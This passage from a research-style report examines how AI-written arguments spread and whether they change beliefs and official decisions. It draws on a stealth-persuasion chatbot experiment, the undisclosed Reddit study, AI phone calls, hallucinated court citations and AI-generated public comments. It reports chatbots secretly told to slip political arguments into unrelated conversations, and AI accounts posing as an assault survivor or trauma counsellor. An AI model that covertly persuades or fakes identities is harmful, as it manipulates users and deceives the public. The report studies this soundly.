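The podcast studies show that AI can influence how people talk. This makes it more plausible that people also absorb reasons from AI without noticing, but it is not evidence that they do. Someone can start saying "mug" because a chatbot did without changing any opinion about mugs. People can also pass on words and arguments separately, as happened in the resident's letter.

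Repeating an argument is also different from believing it. A debater may repeat an argument she rejects, and the models in Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains passed on both sides of a dispute because they were instructed to pass things on. Conversely, people who had come to believe more in a conspiracy theory often left it out of their mock posts. A count of AI-favoured words mainly measures contact with AI text, and a count of repeated arguments measures what people are willing to say, so researchers still have to ask people what they believe.

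### Following an argument through its paraphrases

To follow a claim through a large collection, researchers need to recognize it in different words. A typical procedure has five steps:

1. A language model splits each text into single claims. Costello and colleagues did this with their chatbots' replies and kept only claims specific enough to check.
2. A second program turns each claim into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
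3. A clustering program groups claims whose numbers are close together and leaves out those that fit nowhere.
4. People read a sample from each group to see whether the claims really make the same argument.
5. The researchers find the earliest text in each group and count how many appear in each month after it.

The third step often produces groups that are too broad. When Costello and colleagues clustered participants' descriptions of conspiracy theories, they got 18 topics, such as the moon landing and the assassination of John F. Kennedy, and 47% of the descriptions fitted none of them. A topic contains many arguments, some of them opposed. "Tests narrow what teachers teach" and "there is no evidence that tests narrow what teachers teach" have much the same subject and vocabulary, so a program may well group them together. Costello and colleagues used a separate classifier to record whether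 each of the chatbots' claims supported or opposed the conspiracy theory, and a study of arguments in letters would need something similar.

The opposite error is to miss a paraphrase. *When Lexical Change Misleads* (2026) compared a language model's judgements of whether a topic had kept its meaning over time with human judgements. The correlation was 0.56 for topics whose vocabulary had changed little and only 0.29 for those whose vocabulary had changed a lot. Topics are not single claims, but the result suggests that a model may also miss heavily reworded arguments, which watermarks and searches of chat logs have already missed. The content units that Ghafouri and Ferrara used could partly solve this problem. For the argument about tests, a researcher could look for pressure to raise scores, neglected subjects, and scores that rise while learning doesn't. The resident's sentence about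 practice papers replacing music would match neglected subjects and perhaps pressure to raise scores, even without the word "test".

An argument's first appearance in a collection of texts is hard to interpret because the argument may have circulated earlier in conversations, private chats or pages that no longer exist. If the earliest text predates chatbots, as it surely would for the argument about teaching to the test, AI didn't invent the argument but may still have made it more common. If the earliest text appeared after chatbots did, the argument may be new because its subject is new, such as a law passed last month.

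Researchers tracing an old argument can therefore check whether it became more common than earlier trends predict. Suppose the argument about neglected subjects appeared in 40 of every 1,000 letters about schools in 2020, 50 in 2021, 60 in 2022 and 110 in 2024. The earlier trend would account for 20 of the 50 additional letters per 1,000 since 2022, leaving an excess of 30. Even this excess might have nothing to do with chatbots. If the state introduced a longer test in 2024, that would lead parents to write letters and also to ask chatbots about tests, so the two would rise without either causing the other.

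A researcher could reduce this problem by choosing a comparison as Yakura and colleagues did for words. She would first ask the main chatbots about school tests many times and record which arguments they gave often and which they gave rarely. A longer test should make parents use more of both kinds, whereas chatbots should mainly increase the common ones. But parents and journalists probably also think most readily of the arguments that chatbots give most often, so some of the difference between the two kinds could appear even if nobody had used a chatbot.

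A chatbot's mistakes may be the best way to trace its arguments, because many people can think of the same good argument independently but are very unlikely to invent the same false statistic. If a chatbot cited a nonexistent survey to tell the resident that music lessons had fallen by 31%, and the figure then appeared in letters from three towns, the letters would almost certainly share a source. Researchers could not tell from the letters whether each writer had used the chatbot or read one of the others. The method also works only for arguments that contain such a mistake, and more accurate models will make fewer of them.

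## How much do AI arguments change beliefs in everyday life?

Hidden political arguments in a chatbot's answers seem to change people's views very little when people use the chatbot for their own purposes. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a preregistered field experiment that followed people through more or less ordinary use. Eight weeks of hidden arguments about a policy had about a tenth of the effect of a single open conversation about it. In most earlier experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a subject the researchers had chosen. Those experiments show how well an AI persuades once a conversation is under way, but not how often such a conversation would happen.

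### A chatbot with a hidden aim

In the summer of 2026, the team emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and invited them to use a new chatbot platform. Of these, 4,423 people enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. The platform had web search, voice input and a choice of two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. To make switching easier, the team asked people who already used AI to bring a summary of their preferences from their usual chatbot.

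After four weeks, the team randomly divided 3,160 active participants into three groups. In the stealth group of 1,422 people, the chatbot had a confidential instruction to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone without conditions. When a conversation touched on a topic like jobs, taxes or automation, it was to add a sentence or two about UBI, at most once per conversation. A control group of 1,106 people used the unmodified chatbot. The other 632 also used the unmodified chatbot, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI. The other two groups chatted about autumn instead.

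The team chose UBI to give stealth persuasion a good chance of working, since few Americans have firm opinions about it and it relates to subjects people bring up anyway. Compared with all registered voters in the three states, participants were more likely to be Democrats (about 52% versus 39%) and to have voted in 2024 (83% versus 72%). They also received $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, so they may have used the chatbot more than they otherwise would have.

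### How often did UBI come up?

Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to see UBI mentioned at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. The team then added an economic news story to the daily digest and put suggested questions about money and the economy on the home page, in all three groups so that the comparison remained fair. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had seen a mention of UBI. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks.

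Even with this help, the chatbot raised UBI in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, and when it did, it didn't always argue for its assigned position. Arguments against UBI were harder to fit in and often began by acknowledging the policy's benefits. Only 44% of the group had at least one conversation in which the chatbot clearly argued its side, and the average was 1.2 such conversations per person.

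These arguments were short, with a median of 54 words in sentences about UBI per conversation. Someone with the average number of conversations would therefore have read about 65 words of argument in eight weeks. In the open conversation, the chatbot's sentences about UBI totaled 212 words within a few minutes.

### Being assigned and being exposed

After the eight weeks, the stealth group had moved 0.034 SD further towards the chatbot's position than everyone who had used the unmodified version. The open conversation moved people 0.36 SD. On a 100-point scale with an SD of 24, these effects would be about 0.8 and 8.6 points. The larger effect is close to what the British experiments found for a conversation on a political issue.

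The team also treated one survey question, about a basic income of $1,500 a month, as an imaginary ballot measure. Stealth persuasion shifted the vote by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, and the open conversation shifted it by 21. The confidence interval for the 1-point shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the result is compatible with no effect. The estimate of 0.034 SD is more precise, but its interval also just reaches zero. In seven weekly surveys during the experiment, the team found no effect and no sign of one building up.

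The 0.034 SD figure is the effect of being *assigned* to the stealth chatbot, which statisticians call the intent-to-treat effect. It averages over the whole group, including people who saw nothing about UBI. The effect of being *exposed* is the average change among people who received the argument because of their assignment. Suppose 100 people are assigned to a stealth chatbot and 50 of them encounter its argument. If those 50 change their views by 4 points and the others don't change theirs, the effect of assignment is 2 points and the effect of exposure is 4.

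Exposed and unexposed people may differ in other ways, just as chatbot users and non-users do, so researchers don't compare them directly. They divide the effect of assignment by the extra share of people who were exposed because of it:

effect of exposure = effect of assignment ÷ increase in the share exposed

Among people who answered the final survey, assignment raised the share who had heard the chatbot argue its side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the 0.034 SD effect of assignment by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.067 SD for hearing the arguments, and the team's statistically adjusted estimate is 0.068 SD. Both figures assume that assignment affected opinions only through these arguments. If mentions of UBI that fell short of an argument also persuaded people, both are too high.

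A regulator who wants to know what would happen if a company secretly added such an instruction to its chatbot needs the effect of assignment, while someone studying how an argument affected a person who read it needs the effect of exposure.

Low exposure explains only part of the tenfold gap, since the estimated effect on people who were exposed is still only about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. Timing probably explains another part. Participants rated UBI minutes after the open conversation, but may have seen their last stealth argument weeks before the final survey. Among people who had a conversation offering an opening for UBI within a day of that survey, the estimated effect of exposure was 0.14 SD. This is rough evidence, because these people were not a random sample and the estimate is imprecise. If the estimates are taken at face value, exposure and timing each account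 for a factor of about two, which leaves a factor of about two and a half. The obvious possible explanation for the rest is that the stealth arguments were brief.

Velez and colleagues point out that the third of participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but were no more persuaded. This is weaker evidence against an effect of repetition than it appears. If every conversation added the same amount, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 SD more than the bottom third, a difference the experiment was too small to detect.

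Concealment doesn't seem to have been the obstacle. The team had earlier paid the same participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. It had secretly instructed the chatbot to argue to a random half of them that social media benefits mental health, and to give the rest a balanced account.

| Type of conversation | Who chose the subject | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight weeks of hidden arguments about UBI | The participant | 0.034 SD |
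| Hidden slant on social media | The researchers | 0.17 SD |
| One open conversation about UBI | The researchers | 0.36 SD |
| Open conversation about UBI in a test before launch | The researchers | 0.56 SD (DeepSeek), 0.82 SD (Claude) |

The effect on views about social media was 0.10 SD after three weeks and had nearly vanished after nine. The longest-lasting change was that, for eight weeks after the slanted chats, people were slightly less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. Asking only for people's overall opinion of social media would have missed this.

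### Suspicion, dropout and consent

People in the stealth group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and was trying to persuade them. Each rating rose by about 0.13 SD or a little less, compared with 1.28 and 1.55 SD in the open conversation. Participants weren't asked which subject they had in mind, so these ratings may reflect a vague suspicion rather than recognition of the arguments about UBI. But measured in SDs, the hidden instruction changed people's opinion of the chatbot more than their opinion of UBI.

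The stealth group was also slightly less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it, which Velez and colleagues see as a commercial risk for any company that tries covert persuasion. The behaviour they recorded doesn't yet support this, since the stealth group sent about as many messages as the others and trusted the platform just as much, but participants had a financial reason to continue. A company that pushed harder would take a larger risk. In May 2025, users noticed straight away when xAI's Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

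Dropout is unlikely to have distorted the comparison, because 81% of people in each group answered the final survey and those who did were similar across groups. The team cancelled a further survey planned for four weeks later because the stealth effect was so small. So the experiment doesn't show how much of the open conversation's effect lasted.

All participants agreed to take part, and the consent form mentioned that they might encounter persuasive information. The ethics boards at Yale and Columbia classed the study as exempt, and an alert system let the researchers respond to unsafe conversations. The consent form's mention of persuasion may have made participants more watchful than ordinary users.

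### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers did not ask users for consent, and the accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that a language model had written them. The researchers measured how often the original poster awarded these comments a "delta", the forum's mark for a reply that changed their view.

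The researchers compared three versions of the model. One received only the post. Another also received the person's likely age, gender, location and politics, which a second model had inferred from their earlier posts. A third was trained on comments that had earned deltas. According to the draft paper, these versions earned deltas for 17%, 18% and 9% of their comments, respectively, compared with about 3% for human commenters.

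These figures are weak evidence about everyday persuasion. People who post on the forum have asked for counterarguments, so the AI already had their attention. Deltas are also public, and someone might award one out of politeness. Nobody measured the posters' beliefs before and after, or followed up with them. The human rate came from the forum's ordinary commenters, some of whom presumably put in little effort, rather than from people randomly assigned to reply to the same posts.

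The AI accounts also invented personal histories. One posed as a survivor of sexual assault, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. A reader who awarded a delta to such a comment may have been persuaded by the argument or by the claimed experience, and the experiment can't separate the two.

The study drew severe criticism after the forum's moderators revealed it in April 2025. Nobody on the forum had consented, its rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and the false identities exploited subjects on which people may be vulnerable. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The researchers had also falsely told the model that users had given informed consent. They defended the deception as necessary for a realistic test of a serious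 risk, and said they had read every comment before posting it. The university formally warned the lead researcher, Reddit threatened legal action, and the team agreed not to publish.

Velez and colleagues later showed that researchers can get consent for covert persuasion by asking participants to agree in advance to a study that may try to persuade them, without telling them when or on what subject. This largely answers the claim that deception without consent was necessary, though it doesn't recreate the conditions of a public forum where people don't suspect they are in a study.

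### Telephone calls

Political scientists at Brigham Young and Purdue universities tested AI persuasion by telephone. They recruited about 4,300 American adults through a survey company in May and June 2025, according to Dolan's *Researchers used AI phone calls* (2026). Participants first answered three questions about government spending on defence and three about spending on aid to the poor. An AI then called them to discuss one of the two subjects, chosen at random. According to Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian news report on the study, the calls lasted two to three minutes, and GPT-4o used one of 14 synthetic voices to ask for the person's view and argue for the opposite one.

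On average, the calls moved people towards the AI's position, more on defence than on aid to the poor. The study, published in *PNAS*, was mainly designed to test whether a male voice persuades better than a female one. The researchers' summary, *The Sound of Persuasion*, reports no overall difference, but female voices were less persuasive when they argued for positions that conflicted with gender stereotypes. According to Век, this last result comes from an exploratory analysis and needs further testing.

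The calls show that AI can also persuade people by voice, within a few minutes. They differed from everyday life, though, because participants had signed up for a study and knew beforehand that they would be talking with an AI. A campaign calling strangers would first have to get them to answer and stay on the line.

### What it costs to persuade one voter

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this difficulty in estimating what AI persuasion would cost a campaign. Following the political scientist John Zaller, it divides persuasion into receiving a message and then accepting it. The cost of winning one voter is then the cost of reaching one person divided by the share of those reached who change their minds.

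In one study's first experiment, a chatbot and a video of a teacher each raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later. To estimate the cost of reaching people, the researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat with the bot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, which comes to $3.68 per conversation, including 5 cents for computing. If 5 in 100 people changed their minds, each persuaded voter would cost about $74.

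The figure for conventional advertising depends on a guess about how well a video works outside a study. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts what percentage of the effect measured in the experiment a YouTube advertisement would have. The median answer was 14%, but the team used the lowest, 1%. The second row below shows the cost using the median instead.

| Method | Cost per person reached | People persuaded | Cost per persuaded voter |
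| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouTube advertisement, lowest expert estimate | $0.05 | 5 in 10,000 | $100 |
| YouTube advertisement, median expert estimate | $0.05 | 70 in 10,000 | About $7 |
| Chatbot, through an advertisement on Meta | $3.68 | 500 in 10,000 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through an advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 500 in 10,000 | $53 |
| Chatbot, on the paid survey site Prolific | $2.39 | 500 in 10,000 | $48 |

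The widely quoted conclusion that chatbots persuade voters for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for traditional methods, therefore depends on a very low estimate for advertising. It also assumes that the chatbot works as well on the public as on paid participants. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Newer models might reduce the cost somewhat, since Chen and colleagues found them more persuasive than advertisements in later experiments. But a 50% larger effect would only lower $74 to about $49.

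The framework is more useful for showing how exposure and persuasive strength combine. Of 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, only 73 (about 1 in 113) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Under the team's assumptions, a conversation is 100 times as likely as a video to persuade someone, but so few people have one that the two methods win about the same number of votes per person who sees an advertisement.

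### Campaign texts in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns in the 2026 midterm elections used chatbots to text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes systems that can hold thousands of conversations a day using material approved by the campaign. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia who called himself "personally pretty against AI", used one to help voters feel heard.

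Few people seem to want to talk with campaign chatbots. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites one campaign in which 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to the chatbot, and 10 to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, a campaign that targeted 100,000 voters would get 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations. If 5% of those who replied changed their minds, the campaign would gain 85 votes. The actual gain could be smaller, because some people may reply only to ask the campaign to stop texting.

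Some campaigns use the texts mainly to learn what voters care about, so they can benefit even when the response rate is low. A low rate also reflects the use of text messages, not only the use of AI. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that some people in the texting industry find political messages annoying whether a person or an AI writes them.

### Is attention the bottleneck?

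Simon and Tadepalli both argue that AI persuasion is limited mainly by how much attention people give it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI can out-argue champion debaters when people have agreed to a conversation, but outside a study people can close the chat window. The low exposure in the stealth experiment, the unanswered texts and the ignored advertisements support Simon and Tadepalli's argument, at least for messages people haven't asked for.

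Tadepalli looks for evidence of AI persuasion in the midterm results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans. If the ads had worked, he argues, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

Election results are too coarse to show whether AI advertisements changed votes. Suppose the advertisements reached a fifth of voters and persuaded 1 in 100 of them to switch parties. That would add 0.2 percentage points to one party's share and change the gap between the parties by 0.4 points, a tenth of the polling error. Polls could have underestimated Democrats for many other reasons, and an advertisement made with AI may contain the same arguments as one made without it. The results do count against a very large effect in the Republicans' favour,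 but there was already reason to doubt one.

Even a tiny effect could matter when a company has a billion users, since one percentage point would be 10 million people. But the interval around that one-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, or from 16 million people moved the wrong way to 37 million moved as intended. The estimate also comes from people who were paid to chat and prompted to talk about economics.

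The objection is more convincing for a close local vote. If 60,000 of 200,000 voters used the same slanted chatbot and 1% of them switched from no to yes, the margin would change by 1,200 votes, or 0.6 percentage points. Velez and colleagues agree that effects of this size could matter in a close election. For the margin to change this much, the chatbot would have to push everyone in the same direction. The chatbot in their study argued for UBI with some people and against it with others.

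The experiment also covered only one little-discussed policy, which may not represent the others. The effect would probably be even smaller for most political issues. Immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations on the platform and abortion in 0.04%, compared with 1.8% for economic problems and 4.5% for everyday questions about money and work. People also tend to hold firmer views on immigration and abortion. The experiment is a poorer guide to subjects such as health or shopping, where people consult chatbots because they intend to act on the answer. It also tested only a short written instruction. A company could instead train a model to persuade, or slant the sources it searches, and either might work better.

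The attention argument is weakest when people ask a chatbot for its view. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% were requests for a voting recommendation. More users discuss elections than these percentages suggest. If the conversations were spread evenly, about a third of people who have ten conversations a week would have at least one about elections in eight weeks, and fewer than 1 in 100 would ask how to vote. But a smaller group of politically engaged people probably has most of these conversations, and their minds are harder to change. One week of figures also isn't enough to tell whether such requests are becoming more common.

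When someone does ask about an issue, though, the chatbot's argument doesn't have to fit into a conversation about something else or be limited to two sentences. The resident who wanted the pros and cons of school tests was already giving the subject the attention that campaigns struggle to attract. Her situation was closer to the open conversation about UBI than to the eight weeks of passing remarks, although she had asked for both sides and the chatbot in the experiment gave only one. Writing assistants can get attention without being asked, because their suggestions appear where the writer is already looking.

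## Can AI arguments be followed into official and professional decisions?

Researchers, judges and reporters have traced AI output into medical diagnoses, court filings and at least one federal ruling. Outside experiments, they have rarely been able to show that the output changed a decision.

One reason is that most official decisions happen only once. When Hackenburg and colleagues measured charity donations after AI conversations, many people faced the same choice, including a comparison group that had talked about something else. The council in the example votes on the school test once, and nobody can observe how it would have voted without the resident's letter. Decisions also tend to have several authors. A ruling may combine two sides' briefs, a clerk's draft and a judge's edits.

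Officials usually give reasons for their decisions, but these may not be the reasons that led to them. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) discusses an experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn in which US federal judges decided an appeal. The researchers varied the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant was. The judges tended to favour the sympathetic defendant and paid little attention to the precedent, yet their written reasons discussed precedent and policy rather than the defendant. In a later experiment by Klerman and Spamann, sympathy had no effect, but the judges again paid little attention to the law. If a judge makes up her mind and then has an AI draft the reasons, the ruling will contain AI arguments that did not influence its outcome.

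### Bias that carries over

Experiments avoid some of these problems by giving many people the same decision. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether working with a biased AI makes people's own judgements more biased. Participants saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad. The researchers trained an image-recognition model on the answers of an earlier group, who had said "more sad" 53% of the time. The model gave that answer 65% of the time.

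Fifty new participants then judged 300 sets of faces. For each set, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could change their own. They switched in about a third of the cases where the AI disagreed. The answers they gave before seeing the AI's also shifted. The share that were "more sad" rose from 50% before they worked with the AI to 61% in the last of six blocks. People who saw other participants' answers instead of the AI's showed no such change.

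The label mattered more here than it did for political messages. When the researchers presented the AI's answers as a human's, the share in the last block was only 55%. This is probably because people who have glimpsed 12 faces have little basis for judging an answer except how good they think the adviser is, while people reading an argument can also judge the argument itself.

In a second experiment, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by an average of 25 percentage points raised their estimates by about 2 points. An accurate algorithm improved their estimates by a similar amount. But participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, so an investigator who relied on their accounts would underestimate the biased algorithm's influence.

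In both experiments, the AI kept giving answers until the end, so neither shows whether the bias remained after the AI stopped. A third experiment comes closer to testing this. Participants repeatedly chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. They then looked at pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men, and repeated the task without the pictures. They chose white men 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% afterward, while the share fell slightly in a group that had looked at abstract patterns instead.

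The bias therefore continued after the exposure ended, but only within one session. Glickman and Sharot leave open whether it lasts longer. None of these AI systems gave reasons, so the experiments show that a bias can carry over into later judgements but don't show whether an argument can.

### Radiologists and AI-written reasons

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, studied professionals who did receive reasons. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. Some worked alone, and the others received one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, with its mistakes left uncorrected. The last column below gives two figures, the first for wrong diagnoses with a sound explanation and the second for wrong diagnoses with a faulty one.

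| Advice | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | How often radiologists gave the AI's wrong diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 25%; 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for its first choice | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 63%; 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% (all faulty) |

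Step-by-step reasoning improved diagnoses most, but the AI was also right more often when it reasoned this way. The group shown this reasoning still did better after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The reasoning had no significant advantage when they looked only at cases in which all three kinds of advice were right or all three were wrong, but that comparison leaves out many of the cases where advice could make the most difference. The study is good evidence that this form of advice improved diagnoses, but weaker evidence that the reasons themselves caused the improvement.

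Radiologists were also no less likely to repeat the AI's wrong diagnosis when its explanation was faulty too. The comparison is rough because the cases differed, but it suggests the radiologists responded more to the AI's conclusion than to its argument.

The last column shows agreement with the AI, not influence, because a radiologist working alone might make the same mistake. Studies of judges have the same problem. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms in court, reports that judges in one experiment followed a pretrial risk assessment's recommendations 70% of the time. This figure includes decisions the judges would have made without the assessment.

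An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, shows more directly that wrong advice can change a professional's answer. The researchers gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for mammograms, supposedly from a new AI product, with some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. These gaps combine the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice, so the harm alone is probably smaller.

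In both studies, the researchers recorded every diagnosis and knew what the radiologists had read. It is therefore well established that the radiologists saw the material and that it affected their decisions. We can only infer that the same would happen in a hospital, where doctors can consult colleagues and order more tests.

### Court cases that don't exist

An invented court case can let researchers trace an AI-generated argument into a legal filing, just as an invented statistic about music lessons could let them trace one into letters to newspapers.

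The best-known example comes from a personal injury claim against the airline Avianca. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of such incidents, the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research and submitted a document that cited at least six nonexistent decisions. When the court and the airline challenged the citations, the lawyers produced what looked like copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The fabricated decisions can therefore be clearly traced from ChatGPT to the filing, but the court caught them before they could support a ruling in the passenger's favour.

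Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported a total of 712 cases in late December 2025. By 10 October 2026 there were 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill AI, a vendor that analysed the database. The total tripled in under ten months, though some of the increase may reflect more careful checking by courts.

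Charlotin's database can't be used to measure how much AI influences courts, because it leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed and AI arguments that cite real cases correctly. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. A fake citation isn't conclusive evidence of AI use, since people can invent cases too. Cronkite News (2025) describes a Social Security appeal in Arizona in which 12 of the 19 cited cases were fabricated, misleading or unsupported. The judge called some of the errors "consistent with" AI hallucinations, an inference from the kind of mistake.

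A party can also win despite invented material. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer who learned that his first draft contained made-up quotations, asked Claude to fix them, and submitted the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented and fined him $1,000, but granted part of his motion. Since the judge had already spotted them, that part was presumably granted for other reasons.

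Invented material has also appeared in a court ruling. In June 2025, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. A lawyer pointed out that his opinion contained false quotations and misreported the outcomes of other cases, and Neals withdrew the opinion in July. In a letter that Senator Chuck Grassley made public that October, Neals explained that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission.

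His letter establishes that ChatGPT was used in the research, and the withdrawn opinion shows that the errors reached an official decision, but neither shows that the errors affected the outcome. Neals might have reached the same conclusion from the parties' briefs and used the research only to support it. Even a second opinion with the same result would not settle the matter, because a judge who has already decided a question may not approach it afresh.

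### Letters to legislators

Fake letters to officials used to be easier to spot because many repeated the same text. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million comments on its rules for internet providers, including more than 8 million from an organized campaign and 7 million from a single student's automated script. Only 6% of the comments were unique, and seven texts made up 38% of them all. A language model can word every letter differently, which removes this clue.

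In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested how officials would react to such letters, an experiment they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote letters for and against policies on six issues, including gun control, education and taxes. The researchers trained GPT-3 on these letters and had it write more. They then sent about 7,200 state legislators 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3.

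Legislators replied to the AI letters only about 2 percentage points less often than to human-written ones. The reply rates were almost identical on gun control and health policy, but about 4 points lower for the AI letters on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. Some of the AI letters contained obvious mistakes. In one, a "Rebecca Johnson" called herself a single father.

Kreps and Kriner generated the letters themselves, so their origin is certain. A reply is good evidence that someone in the office dealt with the email and thought it worth answering, but not that the legislator agreed with the argument. The experiment did not measure votes. GPT-3 is also far weaker than current models, so the gap in replies is weak evidence of how convincing AI letters would be today.

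### The campaign against California's clean-heating rules

In June 2025, the board that regulates air quality around Los Angeles voted 7–5 against rules intended to shift sales from gas heaters to electric ones. It had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, whereas most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a republished Los Angeles Times investigation, used public records to trace the comments to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for political campaigns. The consultant who hired CiviClick had already taken credit for the campaign in a sponsored article.

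The headline makes two claims, that AI generated the comments and that they swayed the decision. Neither is established.

| Link | Evidence | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI wrote the comments | CiviClick sells AI writing tools, but its chief executive denies using them in this campaign | Suspected |
| One campaign produced them | Public records, agency staff and the consultant's own account | Established |
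| The named senders had not agreed to them | Three people told the agency they knew nothing about their letters | Established for three people |
| The comments reached the agency | The agency's own records | Established |
| The comments changed the vote | The opinion of agency insiders | Suspected |

The number of emails and some odd details made the agency's staff suspicious. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that one email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. Several messages came from the same CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people.

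Staff then contacted 172 of the named senders. Only five replied: two confirmed that they had sent a letter, and three said they knew nothing about theirs. The number of people unaware of their letters could therefore be anywhere from 3 to 170. Even if all 172 had replied, their answers would show only who had agreed to send a letter, not whether an AI wrote it. A resident might knowingly sign an AI-written letter, and a campaign could add a resident's name to a human-written one without permission.

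The result would have been reversed if two board members had voted the other way, so it's plausible that the emails mattered. But the board also faced pressure from many other sources. According to the consultant, almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened a court challenge to any ban or penalty on gas appliances. The agency, South Coast AQMD, also lists many comment letters from cities, heater manufacturers and business groups.

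In a similar dispute in the San Francisco Bay Area, the decision matched the letters more closely. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that a software company that uses AI emailed at least 85 letters about a rule on gas water heaters. A business group, the Bay Area Council, paid for them. The letters objected to the cost for homeowners and asked for more economic analysis. In spring 2026, staff at the regulator, the Bay Area Air District, recommended a one-year delay. The board approved the delay in November, along with exemptions for low-income owners. In *Air District Board of Directors adopts water heater rule amendments* (Bay Area Air District, 2026), the chair said that board members had raised questions about cost in May and that the new rule "reflects what we heard".

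The payment and the company's role in sending the letters are documented. AI authorship is inferred from the company's use of AI, and the letters' influence is inferred from the timing and the shared argument about cost. The shared argument is weak evidence of influence, because almost anyone who has to replace a water heater might object to the price.

### Following a comment into the final rule

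Influence is easier to trace in US federal rulemaking, because agencies publish the proposed rule, the public's comments, their responses and the final rule. *DOCKET* (2026) links 42.3 million comments to the provisions they discuss. When agencies rewrote a provision, they adopted wording from the comments 11–26% of the time. A researcher could look for known AI-written comments among these matches, though a detector's result alone would be weak evidence that AI wrote a comment.

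A match would show that an agency had restated a comment, but not that the agency would otherwise have left the provision unchanged. Several commenters may have asked for the same change, and staff may already have planned it.

AI could also influence rules by changing which arguments agencies hear. In *DOCKET*, language models that were asked how a rule should change mostly raised the same points as businesses and government bodies. They rarely raised those of labour unions, advocates or individuals, even when told to write from a particular person's perspective. If many people let a model decide what their comment should argue, some objections may become rarer, and an investigator would not find this from any single comment.

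## How would one design an audit of AI influence?

To find out whether a chatbot's arguments change how people think, auditors have to record people's views beforehand, randomly assign the arguments each person sees, and question everyone again some weeks later. The example here is a hypothetical audit in the town with the school test. Real experiments show how large the effects might be and what could go wrong.

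### Two arguments against a school test

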